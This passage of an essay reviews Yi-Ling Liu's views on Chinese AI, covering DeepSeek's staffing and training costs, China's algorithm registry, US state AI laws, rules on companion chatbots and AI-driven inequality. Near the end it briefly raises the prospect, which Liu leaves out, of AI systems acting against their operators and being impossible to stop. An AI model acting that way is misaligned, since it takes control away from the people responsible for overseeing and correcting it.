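Liang said that nobody on the team behind DeepSeek-V2 had come back from overseas, and that most were recent graduates, doctoral interns or people a few years out of university. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of more than 200 researchers named on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Given these numbers, it is hard to argue that DeepSeek depended on American training,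 although author lists don't identify who had the decisive ideas. Leaders of the wider industry have stronger American connections. Many of them used to work at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998 and trained a generation of Chinese computer scientists, according to WireScreen.

#### The $6 million model

DeepSeek became famous partly for its low costs. People often quote about $6 million as the price of R1, but the number comes from the company's technical report on V3, the model underneath it. DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, and multiplied the hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2:

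2.788 million chip-hours × $2 ≈ $5.6 million

The main training run took most of those hours, 2.664 million, or about 54 days on 2,048 chips. The calculation is reasonable for what it covers, and DeepSeek stated plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips. Turning V3 into R1 cost about another $294,000, according to the R1 paper that DeepSeek's researchers published in Nature in September 2025.

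SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on hardware. This is compatible with the $5.6 million figure for a single training run, because a company needs the hardware and many failed experiments before it can do one run that cheaply. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese laboratory could train a strong model efficiently, but not that a newcomer with $6 million could have done the same.

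### How close the models are

Chinese models have since gained many users. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Chinese open-source models' share of usage on one third-party platform was 1.2 per cent at the end of 2024 and later reached nearly 30 per cent at times. That share reflects price and availability as well as quality, and it excludes people who use OpenAI or Anthropic directly.

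Liu gave her own example of this success in an Asia Society talk transcribed by China Books Review. She recalled, with some hedging, that the head of Airbnb had said his company used Alibaba's Qwen and not ChatGPT. Brian Chesky made a narrower claim to Bloomberg in October 2025. He said Airbnb's customer-service agent ran on thirteen models and relied heavily on Qwen, which he called good, fast and cheap, while OpenAI's models played a smaller part. Even so, a large American company had chosen a Chinese model to help serve its customers.

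As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That lag may not matter much for a customer-service agent if the model is cheap and the company can run it on its own machines, but it matters more for the hardest research and programming tasks. Liu's view that America leads in software is therefore still right about the very best models, but many customers do not need to pay for them.

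### The registry and the "free for all"

Liu thinks the biggest difference between China and the United States is how they govern AI. She told The Wire China that American governance was a "free for all", while China had a registry that tracks "every single generative AI tool that is available".

The registry is narrower than that. It first covered recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a feed or a shop. The full details were not public, so Sheehan and Du worked out how it operated from its online user manual (*What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, 2022). The regulator later extended it to generative AI. The registry was about four years old when Afra Wang called it a new sign of tightening.

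Companies must register tools that could have a significant effect on the general public, according to Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek*. A system that a bank builds only for its own staff would not normally meet that test. The registry is still long, with 3,739 entries from about 2,353 companies in April 2025 and 250 to 300 more added each month, according to Gradient Flow's *Inside China's AI Registry*. At that rate it would have passed 6,000 entries by the time Liu's book came out. "Every single" is wrong, but it is a forgivable exaggeration for chatbots that the Chinese public can use.

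Companies that register must undergo security reviews as well as block politically sensitive answers. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, describes a debate over whether Chinese regulators are tightly restricting AI or helping it. The registry does not amount to central planning. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Landscape* used the registration data to study who was building what and where, and its full title describes the result as "a free-for-all, not a central plan", with local governments competing to attract companies. Liu used almost the same phrase for the United States.

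American companies do face rules, mostly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Liu's description was already out of date for the largest laboratories when she gave it. Her contrast with China is more accurate, because these laws mostly require companies to disclose how they manage risk and then allow them to release their models, while a Chinese company must satisfy the regulator before it offers a chatbot to the public.

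### China as a mirror

Liu is sceptical of much of the American excitement about Chinese technology, which she dates to January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Americans who feared losing TikTok moved to Xiaohongshu. Technology founders and commentators then made two-week trips to China and came back amazed by high-speed trains and dancing robots. Liu told Afra Wang that China had become "a projection, a mirror" for American fears and desires, and that the talk revealed nothing about China in particular. Her friends in China said their lives had not radically changed in 2025.

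This is persuasive about the trains, which had been running for years, but less so about AI, because few foreign developers used Chinese models before R1 and many did within a year of it. Liu's best defence is that the skills behind R1 had built up over a long time, while American attention arrived suddenly. She also described the shift as people realising that China was "really catching up", so she does not treat all of it as fantasy.

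For the same reason, Liu asks people to resist the "myth" of an inevitable race between the two countries. The export controls and Chinese state media's pride in rankings are signs of a rivalry. But Liu objects to the word "inevitable", and governments that have chosen a rivalry could also limit it.

Liu thinks the Chinese and American internets are becoming more alike. On both, nationalist voices have become louder, people have withdrawn from public discussion, and the owners of large platforms have moved closer to those in power. Some of the resemblance is old. On the podcast, Liu described how the American company Cisco supplied filtering equipment for the Great Firewall by adapting products it already sold to American employers for blocking certain websites at work. She concluded that companies sell surveillance technology mainly for profit, and that "exporting authoritarianism" is the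 wrong description.

The resemblance has limits. Asked at the Asia Society whether the Chinese internet was in some ways freer, Liu said no, though she thought Chinese users were more aware of the walls around them. Her account of the registry suggests another limit. If Chinese regulators have far more power over AI companies than American regulators do, the two countries' AI products may become more alike while the rules governing them diverge.

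### Dependency, inequality and power

Liu worries mainly about AI's effects on its users. She told The Wire China that social media hacked people's attention, and that AI is now hacking their "attachment patterns" by making them dependent on artificial companions. MiniMax's user numbers show that the market for such companions is large, but they don't measure how many users are dependent. UTS (2026) cites a survey in which 28 per cent of Americans reported an intimate or romantic relationship with AI. That figure is surprisingly high, and must depend a good deal on what respondents counted as intimate.

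China has acted on this worry sooner than the United States. Its regulator drafted rules on human-like AI in December 2025, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. ChinaTalk's *Chinese Labs' Latest Product?* calls China the first country to regulate such services. Providers may not manipulate users into emotional dependence, and the rules limit what minors can use. ByteDance and Alibaba have withdrawn some of their companions. The rules cover how companies design and promote their products, so UTS's summary, "No more AI relationships", goes too far. UTS also connects the rules with China's falling birth rate, so the state may want to restrict artificial companions for reasons that have little to do with users' well-being.

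Liu expects AI above all to deepen inequality between the people who build it and those who use it. The builders she has met in both countries feel in control, while others have no say in whether to take part. Her observation is about power more than income, and she offers no measurements, though economic evidence is starting to appear. According to PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026), AI is beginning to reshape the Chinese job market with the support of state policies, and some economists think those policies might weaken the economy. Liu's division into builders and users also leaves out data labelers, such as the student interns in Zhou and Chen's investigation for Rest of World, who helped build the technology but had less control over it than most users.

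Startup founders and laboratory researchers in China have told Liu that AI will keep power in a few hands, because companies are building it on internet platforms that are already centralised. Although anyone can download an open-weight model, running a large one for millions of people still takes a great many chips, and reaching those people usually takes a platform. Afra Wang said on the podcast that open source stops promoting decentralisation once a state writes it into its five-year plan.

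In her interviews with The Wire China and Wang and her Asia Society talk, Liu does not discuss the possibility that AI systems could act against their operators' wishes and be impossible to stop. This is a gap in an account of companies that are trying to build AGI. She says that no one truly understands the technology, but she finds this hopeful because people may find uses for it that nobody in power expected. Many safety researchers see the same lack of understanding as a danger. The harms she does describe, such as lonely people becoming dependent on chatbots, do not require AGI or a loss of control.

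### Individual lives

Reviewers of *The Wall Dancers* admired its portraits but questioned how much of China they represented. Rebecca Liu described the subjects as "broadly young, educated, and progressive" and wondered whether reading the book was like learning about the United States from the leaders of the Democratic Socialists of America. Strange Horizons asked what factory workers, teachers and farmers do online, and found that the book often presents China through its relationship with America. Asian Review of Books pointed out that the censored internet meets many people's needs.

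Liu writes in the book that she turned to the margins because she believes the most creative "dances" happen there. She never claimed that her subjects were typical. The book was shortlisted for the 2026 Orwell Prize, and the prize's comment treats this focus on the margins as the book's strength. The comment, quoted in Five Books' *Books by Yi-Ling Liu*, praises a deeply reported work centred on "voices of Chinese people on the ground", which it calls rare.

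The reviewers' objection matters more for AI. People who are skilled at evading censors can show what the system allows, but competitiveness depends partly on how hundreds of millions of ordinary people use a product and whether they will pay for it. Liu came closer to those people in her article about ordinary users who turn to chatbots as therapists.
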